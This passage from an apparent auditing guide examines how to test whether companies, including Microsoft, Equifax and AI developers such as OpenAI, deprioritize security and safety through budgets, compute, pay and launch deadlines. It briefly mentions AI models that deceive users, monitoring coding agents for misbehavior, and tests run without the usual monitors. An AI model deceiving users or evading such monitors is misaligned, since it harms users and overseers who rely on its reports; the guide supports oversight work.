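Refused requests are the most informative because they show that somebody identified a need and somebody else decided against meeting it. A high refusal rate can still have an innocent explanation. Money may be short across the company, or the security team may ask for twice what it needs because it expects managers to halve the request. Comparing the security team with product teams helps show whether money is short everywhere. To check for inflated requests, the auditor can match each refused request to a risk that the company had already recorded. If managers rated a risk as severe and then refused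 the money to reduce it without giving a reason, the case that they deprioritized security is strong.

Few refusals may also mean that staff have given up asking. The auditor should ask team leaders for early drafts of their budgets and find out what they cut before submitting the final versions.

The auditor should compare vacancies similarly, since PwC noted that skilled security staff were scarce. If security posts stay open for nine months and equally specialized product posts for three, the auditor should look at the salaries offered and how much time managers spent recruiting. Long vacancies in both groups would suggest a difficult labor market.

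Comparing security resources with the size of the business can reveal a decline that totals hide. Suppose a developer expands its security team from 40 people to 60 while its technical staff grows from 1,000 to 3,000. It can truthfully say the team has grown by half, but relative to technical staff the team has shrunk from 4% to 2%. This is a reason to ask questions rather than proof of a problem, because some security tasks don't grow with the company. It is more worrying if the number of unfixed flaws or unexamined alerts is also rising.

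### Compute and researchers' time

These measures carry over to AI developers, but money matters less there. Safety researchers test their ideas by training and running models, and they need the same chips that the company wants for its products and its next model. Leaders usually divide the chips among teams, so a safety team can have plenty of money for salaries and still be unable to run its experiments.

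Large computing clusters use scheduling software, which normally records who submitted each job, how many chips it used and for how long. An auditor can add up each team's use from these records, but should adjust the total for the type of chip, because a new one may do several times the work of an old one. The auditor should also check waiting times, because a team that can use chips only when nobody else wants them cannot plan a long experiment, even if its yearly total looks adequate.

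A developer could inflate a safety team's total computing use by running product work under the team's account or by temporarily giving the team idle capacity shortly before the audit. Reading the descriptions of randomly chosen jobs should catch the first trick, and monthly figures should reveal the second. The auditor also needs the team's requests for computing power, since usage records omit experiments that never ran.

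Senior researchers' time is harder to measure. Headcount gives a new graduate and a scientist with ten years' experience equal weight, although the scientist may be one of the few people able to design the work or secure resources for it. Project lists, code contributions and calendars give a rough idea of how senior researchers spend their time. A company can name a famous researcher as head of a safety project that the person rarely works on, so the auditor should ask the project's junior staff who actually directs them.

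### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher, led the team. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) quotes the company's announcement that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort."

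OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute."

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set each team's share of compute every quarter, and researchers could request more between budgets. According to these people, leaders routinely rejected the team's extra requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but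 one person said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, who soon returned as chief executive. Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If it began in November, the team's resources depended on Sutskever's standing, but if it existed from the start, leaders may never have budgeted for the pledge. An auditor could tell which account is right from OpenAI's quarterly allocations.

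Leike had firsthand knowledge and spoke on the record, but he had lost a dispute over resources. Kahn's other sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. The central point is credible because Leike and these sources agree on it. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The team was probably not too small to use its share of computing power, because it kept asking for more while it was far below 20%.

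The reports don't compare these refusals with how other teams' requests were treated. Chips were scarce, and leaders may have refused most requests from every team. The refusals would be much stronger evidence that leaders had deprioritized safety work if product teams usually got what they asked for. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work, and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development. They could therefore argue that OpenAI had moved safety resources rather than cut them. Comparing the total compute for all safety work before and after May 2024 would test that argument.

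Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August 2024, including the cofounder John Schulman. Departures alone are ambiguous, since competitors also recruit such people. According to a later magazine investigation summarized by Tech Brew, the Superalignment team received around 1% to 2% of compute, on the oldest hardware. The investigation also quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects."

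OpenAI has since made other promises, including the extra compute for monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the company also points to a $25 billion commitment by its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, to health and "technical solutions to AI resilience." The Foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion of it within a year of March 2026. OpenAI's answer does not divide the $25 billion between the two areas, and none of it should count as compute for the company's own safety researchers unless OpenAI can show that they receive it.

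### What 20% could mean

The 2023 pledge was also hard to check because it was based on the compute "secured to date", an amount that stayed fixed while OpenAI kept acquiring chips. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing capacity on the day of its pledge, and its capacity over the next four years is 100, 200, 400 and 800 units. That gives it 1,500 unit-years in all, where a unit-year is one unit running for a year. Each row below shows the safety team's compute in each year under one possible reading of a 20% pledge.

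| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of capacity as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20 units held every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20 unit-years in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20 unit-years in total, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

The promise covered only computing power "secured to date", though many people who heard "20%" probably imagined a fifth of the company's computers, as in the top row. If the team holds 20 units throughout, its share of capacity falls from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth, even though the company keeps its promise.

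One of Kahn's sources said the team at OpenAI never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. In the example, a team that received 1% to 2% in the first year would be far short under the two middle readings but on schedule under the last. OpenAI could have used that last reading to claim that it had not yet broken its promise. However, leaving most of the compute until the final year makes little sense when the aim is to solve a research problem within four years, and the claim became hard to defend once OpenAI disbanded the team.

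If a company has pledged a percentage of its computing power, the auditor should ask it to restate the pledge as hours on a specific type of chip, with an amount due each quarter and a named team to receive it. If managers cannot agree on these details, they probably never turned the pledge into a budget. The auditor should report this separately from any shortfall, because a vague pledge needs a different remedy from a broken one.

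### What developers disclose about safety staff

The Future of Life Institute asked developers roughly how many full-time technical staff worked in teams focused on AI safety research, counting each person once. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+" and described the team's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's safeguards. OpenAI named two leaders and eight areas of work but gave no headcount. Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no headcount either. The published survey shows no answer to this question from Google DeepMind. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the survey.

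The only headcount in those answers came from Z.ai, which the institute's reviewers graded D- overall. Z.ai deserves credit for answering, and the other companies do not necessarily have fewer people. But without numbers, outsiders cannot calculate what share of a developer's researchers work on safety or whether that share is shrinking. Team names are a poor substitute because a team may have 50 people or two. An auditor with access can take the count from payroll records and ask managers what each person worked on in the last quarter.

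### When safety work also improves the product

Any such count depends on what the company calls safety. For example, developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can make it both less harmful and more pleasant to use. Monitoring coding agents protects the company from misbehavior and catches errors that would annoy customers. If all of this counts as safety, a developer can report a large safety budget while doing only what it would have done anyway for commercial reasons. Leaving it all out would penalize a developer for finding methods that serve both purposes.

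An auditor who wants to know how well the company protects people should count safety work that also serves commercial goals, because being profitable doesn't make a safeguard less effective. To judge culture, the auditor should concentrate on work that the company would not have paid for on commercial grounds alone, because only that work required it to give something up. The proposals teams wrote to request resources are the best evidence of why managers approved the work, though teams may have learned to emphasize revenue because managers respond to it.

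Reporting a range helps. Suppose that 5 of a developer's 100 researchers do work that serves only safety, and 15 do work that serves both safety and the product. The auditor can report that between 5% and 20% of researchers work on safety, and describe what the 15 do. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute similarly asks companies to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. This distinction is a useful start, but longer-term research can also have commercial value, so the auditor still has to look at individual projects.

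Definitions must stay the same from year to year. If the reported safety share rises from 5% to 15% but nobody has changed projects, the company has only changed its labels. Work can also change while the labels stay the same, as when managers borrow safety researchers to help with a launch but still count them as safety staff. Comparing a few researchers' job records with their official assignments, especially in the month before a release, would catch both problems.

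## Checking pay, promotion, pricing and release deadlines

A well-funded security team can still lose arguments with product managers whose pay depends on shipping. An auditor therefore has to examine bonus formulas, promotion cases, sales targets, price lists and launch calendars to find out what employees gain or lose by putting security first. Microsoft is a well-documented example, partly because US law requires listed companies to publish how they pay their top executives.

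### Charging extra for security logs

Only Microsoft's premium license included the log that exposed the 2023 intrusion, so an agency with a cheaper license could not have written the State Department's alert. The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote that charging for such logs is a "course of business" that "should stop." It wanted cloud providers to agree on a minimum standard with CISA. Customers would get a free record of all access to their business data, including the provider's own access, and providers would keep the records for at least six months.

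Microsoft had already conceded much of this. The week after the intrusion became public, it and CISA announced that more customers would get detailed logs at no extra charge, according to Help Net Security's *Thanks Storm-0558! Microsoft to expand default access to cloud logs*. MSSP Alert reported that the changes would start in September 2023 and that Microsoft would keep standard customers' logs for 180 days instead of 90. The speed of the announcement suggests that technology had not been the main obstacle, although Microsoft and CISA may have been discussing the change for some time.

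A log differs from an ordinary paid extra when customers need it to discover a failure in the provider's own product. There is still a case for charging for logs, because storing them costs money and many customers never read them. Naraine's *Microsoft’s Security Chickens Have Come Home to Roost* puts Microsoft's security revenue at $20 billion a year and criticizes the company for using its own security problems to sell more expensive packages.

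For each security feature that costs extra, an auditor can ask whether customers would still need it if the company's own controls had worked. The internal paper that set the price should show whether security staff objected, and sales targets should show whether the company pushes these features after an incident. A company can get around this check by making a log free but leaving it switched off or deleting it after a few days, so the auditor should try to use the log from an ordinary customer account. At an AI developer, the equivalent feature is a record of what an AI agent did in a customer's systems. If only the most expensive plan includes that record, other customers will be slow to notice misbehavior.

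### An engineer's warnings about Microsoft's login software

In June 2024 ProPublica published the account of Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft security specialist. In 2016, while investigating a break-in at a technology company, he began studying software called Active Directory Federation Services. Organizations ran it on their own servers so that employees could log in once for both office and cloud programs. Harris realized that an intruder who reached such a server could copy its private key, forge login tokens and enter the organization's cloud accounts as any employee. The intrusion would look like legitimate activity and leave little trace.

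Microsoft's security response center, which decides whether reported flaws need fixing, declined to act. Its staff reasoned that an attacker would first have to break into the customer's own server, which they regarded as the security boundary. Harris then proposed telling customers to turn off the single login until Microsoft had a permanent fix.

Harris says that Mark Morowczynski, a product manager, objected that a public warning would alert attackers. Morowczynski also feared alienating the federal government while Microsoft was pursuing a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract, and losing an advantage over Okta, a rival whose users had to log in twice. Harris recalls him calling it "a business decision, not a technical one."

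Two outside firms, CyberArk in 2017 and Mandiant in 2019, publicly described the weakness. Harris left Microsoft in August 2020. Four months later, the SolarWinds attack became public. Russian hackers had used the weakness to take data from federal agencies. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the single login, as Harris had proposed three years earlier. It later developed an efficient way to detect the effects of such an attack, but sold it as part of a paid add-on.

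Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. A spokesperson said that protecting customers was always the company's highest priority and that its assessment had "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus." The claim of consensus has some support, because CyberArk described the weakness to a private group of about ten researchers from various companies before publishing, and most of them dismissed it. Harris's proposal also had a drawback, since it would have prevented federal employees from using their mandatory smart cards to reach cloud services.

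Harris now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor. Three former colleagues remember him complaining at the time, and an official at the New York Police Department confirmed that Harris had warned him and that the department had acted on the warning. It is therefore very likely that Harris warned about the weakness and that Microsoft left it in place. Microsoft's reasons are less certain because the evidence for them is mostly Harris's memory of conversations, and neither Morowczynski nor his director returned ProPublica's calls. An auditor would look for the product group's emails from those weeks and any mention of the flaw in papers about the Pentagon bid.

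Other former employees said product managers' pay depended on releasing new products and features that brought in revenue, a general incentive that could have produced many such decisions. Nate Warfield, who worked at the response center for four years from 2016, said people won promotion for releasing "the next new shiny thing in Azure," Microsoft's cloud service, not for fixing security bugs. The center was also short of staff and received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month, so some refusals may have had more to do with workload than with revenue.

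### How much of executives' pay depends on security

Before testifying to Congress in June 2024, Smith announced that Microsoft would tie senior executives' bonuses to security. ITPro reported that one-third of the "individual performance" part of the bonus would depend on a review of their cybersecurity work. A board committee would carry out the review with advice from an independent third party, which Microsoft did not name. TechRadar's *Microsoft set to dock bosses' pay* dates the change to the fiscal year that began on July 1, 2024.

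When security determines a third of one part of a bonus, it can still affect only a small share of total pay. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) gives enough detail to work out the share for Nadella. Stock makes up 83% of his target pay. His target cash bonus is three times his salary, so it accounts for three-quarters of the remaining 17%, or about 12.8% of the total. A tenth of that bonus depends on security, which is about 1.3% of his target pay.

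| Part of Nadella's target pay | Share of total | What decides the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 83% | Revenue growth in cloud, consumer services and Xbox, adjusted for shareholder returns |
| Cash bonus: financial results | 8.9% | Revenue and operating income |
| Cash bonus: products and customers | 1.3% | Directors' assessment |
| Cash bonus: culture | 1.3% | Directors' assessment |
| Cash bonus: security | 1.3% | Directors' assessment |
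| Salary | 4.3% | Fixed |

For Microsoft's other top executives, these assessments determine half of the cash bonus. If the three categories count equally, security determines about a sixth of the bonus and roughly 2% of target pay.

In the first year of the new formula, the directors scored Nadella at 140% of target for security, 160% for products and customers, and 155% for culture. His total cash bonus was 127.4% of target. If he had scored zero for security, it would still have been 113.4%.

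The directors' reasons for the security score mostly describe effort. They credited Nadella with starting a European program, helping more than 700 rural hospitals, and assigning the equivalent of 34,000 engineers to security. Smith had given Congress the same engineering figure before that fiscal year began. The directors also cited "quantifiable progress" in areas such as protecting identity systems, but gave no figures for it.

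ProPublica calculated that Microsoft's shares rose 106% in the three and a half years after the SolarWinds attack became public. That gives little support to an argument Microsoft could make, that stock-based pay also rewards security because a serious breach would hurt sales and the share price.

Directors can also depart from a formula. For the fiscal year that ended in June 2024, Nadella asked them to reduce his cash bonus because of the security failures. He received about $5.2 million, roughly half of what he would otherwise have earned, but his total pay still rose to about $79 million. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his total pay was $96.4 million the next year and $90.6 million the year after, and that weaker Xbox revenue helped reduce his latest cash bonus.

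Since August 2024, Microsoft has required every employee to account for security work in performance reviews, and it has warned that neglecting this work could affect promotions, raises and bonuses. It did not publish a percentage weighting for security, so an auditor would have to read the reviews to see whether managers took it into account.

### Whether safety bonuses work

There is little direct evidence that tying pay to security reduces breaches. Industrial companies have linked pay to safety for much longer, and their experience shows that the results depend heavily on what is measured. Everyday accidents are frequent enough to count, but the count is a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people, nine of whom worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. The company still told shareholders that it had achieved its "best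 year in safety performance," based on its overall incident statistics, and paid part of the safety bonus to its executives, who donated the money after public criticism.

Bonuses for low incident counts may also discourage people from reporting incidents. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found only six studies of the effects of safety incentive programs. Two examined injury reporting, and neither found a relationship between the programs and reporting. Experts and industry officials nevertheless told the office that rewarding low injury rates may discourage reporting. The two negative results are not very reassuring, because unreported injuries are hard to count.

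Security incidents are often easier to hide than injuries, because a manager can downgrade an alert. The criteria Microsoft lists for its executives, such as finding risks and fixing them faster, don't reward staying quiet about incidents, but they leave a lot to the directors' judgment. Better measures are ones that employees can't improve by keeping quiet, such as how quickly a team fixes serious flaws that outsiders found or how it responds to an unannounced exercise.

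### Pay and share sales at AI developers

Little evidence has been published about pay at AI developers. Privately held companies do not have to publish their executives' bonus formulas, and none of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's safety index is specifically about pay. Microsoft, which also develops AI models, is a partial exception. Its directors counted new AI products and their millions of users toward Nadella's score for products. They mentioned responsible AI under culture, as part of his work on public policy. There was no separate category for preventing harm from AI models.

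Many employees of AI developers receive part of their pay in shares, and those at private companies can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale. If a sale is due soon after a launch, everyone who holds shares, including the people testing the model, has a reason to want the launch to succeed on time.

OpenAI was planning such a sale, which valued the company at about $86 billion, when its board fired Altman in November 2023. The firing put the sale in doubt, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless he returned. The episode shows that a board that intervenes may be acting against the immediate financial interests of almost everyone in the company. How much the money influenced employees is unclear, because loyalty to Altman and anger at the directors' vague explanation probably mattered too.

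Shares can also encourage caution, because a disaster could make them worthless, but only if their holders cannot sell first. An auditor should ask how long leaders and senior researchers must hold their shares, and compare the dates of their past and planned share sales with the launch calendar.

Developers publish almost nothing about how they promote safety staff. The main risk is that when a tester finds a serious problem and delays a colleague's product, that colleague or their manager contributes to the tester's performance review. The auditor should find out who writes these reviews and whether a finding that delayed a launch counted for or against the person who made it.

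### Testing time before a launch

A launch date can put pressure on testers even if nobody's bonus depends on it. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o and that its safety team had squeezed a new set of tests for catastrophic risks into one week. One person said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests said they had been sufficient but that the company was rethinking its approach.

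In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine a later model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. That is plausible, so the number of days alone is a poor measure of testing quality. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Automation speeds up tests a company already knows how to run, but it may not help people discover a problem nobody thought to test for.

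Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model, and published one about three weeks later. A Google product leader told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the company had already tested the model for safety. If so, only the report was late, but outsiders could not check this when people began using the model.

Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had completed one set of evaluations three days later than its safety framework required, and judged that this posed minimal risk. The delay was trivial, but it could be identified only because the framework had set a deadline for the tests.

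These examples rely heavily on anonymous sources and the companies' own statements. They show why an auditor has to know who can move a launch date, though not that any of the models was unsafe to release. If the executive who sets the date can also overrule the testers, the testers may stop asking for more time. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override its internal safety advisory group. The index also said it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of executives, and it found no procedure at xAI connecting a failed safety threshold to the decision to release.

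### Sampling promotions, comparing bonuses and tracing a launch

The auditor should begin with promotions, because they affect more people than executive bonuses do. The company supplies a list of everyone it considered for promotion in the past two years, and the auditor randomly selects about 30 successful cases from product and research teams. For each one, the auditor notes whether the written case credits the person with launches, revenue, technical results, or preventing and fixing problems. If none of the 30 mentions security or safety work, probably fewer than 10% of all successful cases in those teams do.

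The auditor should also read some rejected promotion cases and look up what happened to people who had recently delayed a release. Managers can game the check by adding a sentence about safety to every case. The auditor can detect this by looking for identical wording and for claims that don't match any repair ticket or test report.

The second check compares bonus criteria with the company's stated values. Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) describes security and quality as "non-negotiable," while security directly decides about 1.3% of the chief executive's target pay. This mismatch doesn't prove hypocrisy. A company may treat security as a basic duty and dismiss people who neglect it, in which case the auditor should ask for examples. The auditor should also collect several years of bonus scores. If every executive earns at least the full safety bonus every year, whatever happened,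 the bonus works like salary. Companies can also choose easy targets or make up for a reduced bonus with a larger stock award. To detect the latter, the auditor should compare total pay.

For the third check, the auditor picks one major release, without letting the company choose it, and works backward:

1. Find the earliest document that names the launch date, and identify who wrote it and why they chose that day. A competitor's launch, a conference or a share sale may explain it.
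2. Compare the original test plan with the tests that staff completed before the launch, and list any they shortened, dropped or postponed.
3. Establish when the people approving the release received the results, and how long they had to read them.
4. Ask the testers whether they wanted more time, whom they told, and what answer they got.

Setting a release date before testing ends is normal, since a large launch takes months to organize. The auditor looks for signs that bad results could have changed the date, and developers do sometimes delay or shelve a model. A company can disguise a fixed date by calling it a target until the last day. Bookings for advertising and events, and contracts with launch partners, are harder to disguise because outsiders hold copies. A company can also disguise a fixed date by releasing the model early as a "preview" and finishing the tests afterward, so the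 auditor should count the launch from the day people outside the company could first use the model.

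## Checking decisions: delayed fixes, exceptions and unheeded warnings

Most conflicts between safety and speed are smaller and less open than a launch. A team postpones a security fix because installing it would interrupt service to customers, or lets a temporary exception run for another quarter. An auditor can learn more from these choices than from the company's written policies. Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, already had a strict policy on fixing security flaws when hackers stole personal data on more than 145 million people in 2017.

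### How the Equifax breach happened

Both houses of Congress investigated the Equifax breach. The House Oversight Committee's Republican staff spent 14 months on the case, reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents and conducted transcribed interviews with three former employees, according to the committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report, *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach* (2019), drew on more than 45,000 pages of documents and compared Equifax with its two largest competitors, Experian and TransUnion.

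On March 8, 2017, the Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax's security staff about a critical flaw in Apache Struts, widely used software for building web applications. The flaw had the highest possible severity score and was easy to exploit. Equifax's policy gave the IT department 48 hours to patch a critical flaw, but the department did not patch this one until August.

Staff responded to the warning on March 9 by emailing an alert to more than 400 people. The developer who knew that Equifax used Struts was not on the list, and the developer's manager was on it but did not forward the alert. On March 14 the company added rules to block attempts to exploit the flaw, and they stopped several that day. Scans of the network found no vulnerable copy of Struts, and because Equifax had no complete inventory of its software, nobody could tell that the scans had missed one. Staff discussed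 the flaw at their monthly threat meetings in March and April but not at later ones. None of the IT and security leaders regularly attended those meetings.

On May 13, nine weeks after the 48-hour deadline, hackers got in through a website where consumers could dispute items in their credit reports. They then reached other databases, partly with unencrypted passwords that employees had saved in a shared folder.

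Equifax could not see the theft because it had let the digital certificate it needed to monitor the website's traffic properly expire. The Senate subcommittee dates the lapse to November 2016, while the House Oversight Committee counts 19 months without a valid certificate. On either account, the monitoring had stopped working months before the hackers arrived. The lapse was part of a wider problem, as the House staff found that more than 300 certificates had expired, including 79 for monitoring critical parts of the business.

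On the night of July 29, staff replaced dozens of expired certificates as part of unrelated work and almost immediately noticed suspicious traffic. They took the website offline the next day, 78 days after the hackers entered. The chief executive learned of the breach on July 31, began telling the company's directors on August 22 and told the public on September 7.

### Which failures were choices

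Nobody at Equifax seems to have decided to leave Struts unpatched. One former manager told the Senate investigators that the response to the flaw was "not only defensible but justifiable," and the chief information officer did not think the company could have done anything differently. These views have some merit as a defense of the security staff's work in March, because the staff passed on the warning within a day, blocked attacks and searched for the software.

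The company's conduct before March is harder to defend. In 2015 Equifax's internal auditors reviewed how it installed patches and found more than 8,500 known flaws still unfixed over 90 days after the recommended deadline. More than 1,000 of these were on systems that outsiders could reach, and the auditors rated them as medium risk or higher. The auditors also reported that Equifax had no complete inventory of its technology and relied on what they called an "honor system," in which the IT department told the security department when it had installed a patch, and a scan that found nothing counted as confirmation.

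Both problems remained in 2017, and together they explain why nobody found the vulnerable copy of Struts. The internal auditors never checked whether managers had fixed the problems. In August 2017, after the breach, the head of internal audit told the chief security officer that the team had "not done a formal follow-up."

Several employees dismissed the 8,500 figure. Their doubts may have been reasonable, since a scanner can list many flaws that attackers would struggle to use. But the missing inventory was a serious problem whatever the true number of flaws. The 2015 audit is free of hindsight bias, because the auditors wrote it two years before anybody knew which flaw the hackers would use.

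Equifax most clearly chose efficiency over security in the design of its network, which let the hackers move from the website to other databases. With a directness reviewers rarely see, the company told the subcommittee that it had arranged its systems this way to support "efficient business operations rather than security protocols."

The House investigators found that the chief security officer reported to the chief legal officer, while the IT department was under the chief information officer. The security department looked for flaws and the IT department installed the patches. The House Oversight Committee blamed unclear lines of authority for a gap between the company's IT policies and what its staff did. The chief information officer told the Senate investigators that patching was a "lower level responsibility that was six levels down." Separating the departments can make sense, because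 security staff who report to the head of IT may hesitate to criticize IT. But a company that separates them needs someone below the chief executive who can settle disputes and will notice when work stalls between them.

Equifax's competitors showed that a faster response was practical. TransUnion began patching Struts within days. Experian hired a specialist firm that March to search for the flaw, then took a vulnerable server offline. Both companies kept inventories and used software to confirm that patches had worked. The Senate subcommittee found no sign that hackers had tried to use the flaw against either company, so the absence of a breach is weak evidence that faster patching protected them. Neither had a written policy for tracking certificates, so Equifax was no worse than its peers on that point.

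The House staff called the Equifax breach "entirely preventable." Equifax disputed many of their findings, according to SiliconANGLE's *Congress finds Equifax failed to take basic security measures* (2018). The Democratic staffs of the House Oversight and Science Committees accepted the findings in *What the Next Congress Should Do to Prevent a Recurrence* (2018), and objected mainly that the majority had disregarded their proposed reforms. The Senate subcommittee criticized the culture most strongly, finding "a broader culture of complacency toward cybersecurity preparedness." It had better grounds than the Cyber Safety Review Board had for its verdict on Microsoft, because it had an internal audit from before the breach and named the practices that managers had left unchanged. A former director at Equifax also said that "security wasn't first" there before the breach.

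### Measuring delay

An auditor can turn the failures at Equifax into five measures and apply them to a company that has not had a breach.

| Measure | What to calculate | Equifax's record |
|---|---|---|
| Age of open findings | The share of serious flaws past the company's own deadline, and how late they are | More than 8,500 flaws over 90 days late in 2015 |
| Exceptions with no expiry date | The share of exceptions that have no end date or that managers keep renewing | A website without proper monitoring for at least eight months |
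| Risks nobody signed for | Serious overdue flaws without a risk acceptance from someone who could have ordered the fix | A chief information officer who placed patching six levels below him |
| Time from warning to action | Days until the right person received the warning, until someone made a decision, and until the fix | About five months to patch Struts, and a warning that never reached the key developer |
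| Repeat findings | Problems that turn up again in a later audit, test or incident | No complete inventory in 2015 or 2017 |

Companies often report the average time they take to fix a flaw, which can be misleading because it leaves out flaws that are still open. Suppose a team learns of 100 serious flaws, fixes 80 of them in ten days each and leaves the other 20 open. Its average repair time is ten days, and it will still be ten days a year later, when those 20 flaws are a year old. The share of flaws past the deadline, 20% in this case, includes the open ones. Managers can improve that figure without fixing anything by extending the deadline or giving a flaw a lower severity rating, so the auditor should apply the original deadline and rating to every flaw.

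Late fixes can also result from a shortage of engineers. The auditor can test this by checking how quickly the same engineers repair faults that stop customers from paying. If they fix those within hours but leave security flaws of similar difficulty open for months, the company has enough skilled people and has chosen to put other work ahead of security.

Exceptions usually begin for a good reason. Microsoft's halt to key rotation after its 2021 outage would have been easy to defend if it had been limited to two months. The auditor should look for an end date and evidence that someone reconsidered the exception when that date arrived. A company can pass a check on end dates by renewing every exception automatically, so the measure also includes the number of renewals.

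The number of repeat findings depends on how often audits are done. Equifax never did a second audit of its patching, so it would have had no repeat findings. The auditor should count missing follow-up audits as well. Signed risk acceptances can also mislead, because a manager who signs 200 of them in an afternoon has probably not considered any. The auditor can detect this from the time between signatures.

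### Reconstructing a single decision

These figures show an auditor where to look, but they seldom show why a fix was late. For that the auditor has to choose a few cases and work out what happened in each. If all of them ended badly, the auditor will repeat the mistake of judging a company only by its failures. A random sample of ten overdue fixes and ten that engineers made on time would be a reasonable start. For each case, the auditor takes these steps:

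1. **Fix the date.** Choose the day on which someone could have acted, and collect only the documents that existed by then. A colleague who does not know the outcome can read them and say what they would have done.
2. **Find the person who decided.** This may be someone other than the person who signed. If nobody decided, record that, because the remedy for a missing decision differs from the remedy for a bad one.
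3. **List the alternatives and their costs.** Include partial measures, such as fixing only the systems that outsiders can reach. Use estimates from the time where they exist.
4. **Compare the records with what people remember.** Read the messages and minutes before the interviews, and ask about any reason that appears only in the interviews.
5. **Name the goal that won.** It may have been revenue, a deadline, convenience or a different security problem.

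Equifax's unfixed audit findings show how far an auditor can follow these steps using published evidence. The natural date to use is the day managers received the 2015 audit report. By then they knew the number of overdue flaws and their severity ratings, and they knew that the company had no inventory and did not verify its patches.

The second step is less successful because the executive summary of the Senate report does not identify anyone who decided to leave the findings open. The IT department would presumably have had to make most of the fixes, the security department was responsible for scanning, and internal audit should have returned to check. Each could have assumed that another department was following up on the findings.

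Managers could instead have completed the inventory, bought software to verify patches or ordered a second audit. Listing only internet-facing systems would have been cheaper and would have covered the website the hackers later used. Experian and TransUnion had adopted the first two measures, so a company in the same business could afford them, though an auditor would still want Equifax's own cost estimates.

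Many of the written records are gone because Equifax employees discussed the discovery of the breach and the response to it on an internal chat system that the company had left on its default setting, which did not save messages. On August 22, 2017, Equifax ordered staff to preserve documents about the breach, but it did not start saving chats until September 15, which was 48 days after it discovered the intrusion. Before agreeing on a start date for an audit, an auditor should therefore check how long the company keeps its chats.

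The evidence supports a finding that Equifax deprioritized security, since its managers had the written warning and two years to act on it. It is still unclear what, if anything, they put ahead of security. If the IT department asked for money to build an inventory and executives refused, they gave something else priority, but if nobody asked, the failure is better described as complacency.

### Applying the measures to AI developers

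The five measures work without much change for a developer's ordinary security flaws, such as an unpatched server that holds model weights. They work less well for faults in the models themselves. Engineers may know that a model deceives users in some situations but have no reliable way to stop it. Counting the days until a complete fix would then be unfair, so the auditor can instead count the days until someone restricted the model's use, added monitoring or accepted the risk in writing.

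AI developers also replace their models every few months. A company could close every finding about a model when it retires the model, even if the successor has the same problems. The auditor should keep each finding open until a test shows that the successor does not have the problem.

Exceptions at an AI developer may include a test run without the usual monitors, a release before an evaluation ends, or an employee's unusually broad access to model weights. Warnings include both automated alerts and emails. The June 27 advice that OpenAI's cybersecurity test could continue would be a good decision for auditors to reconstruct.

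The auditor can start with the company's framework to find out who made a decision. *All the lab's AI safety plans* describes who was responsible for decisions in 2025. Anthropic planned to refer high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Google DeepMind listed three internal councils that might approve a response. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group assessed models and reported to the company's leaders and a board committee. The minutes of these bodies should show whether they considered alternatives or approved what the product team had already arranged.

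### Safety frameworks that changed near a release

A developer that is about to break its own rule can delay the model, grant an exception or rewrite the rule. Rewriting the rule leaves the least evidence, because the developer then complies with its framework.

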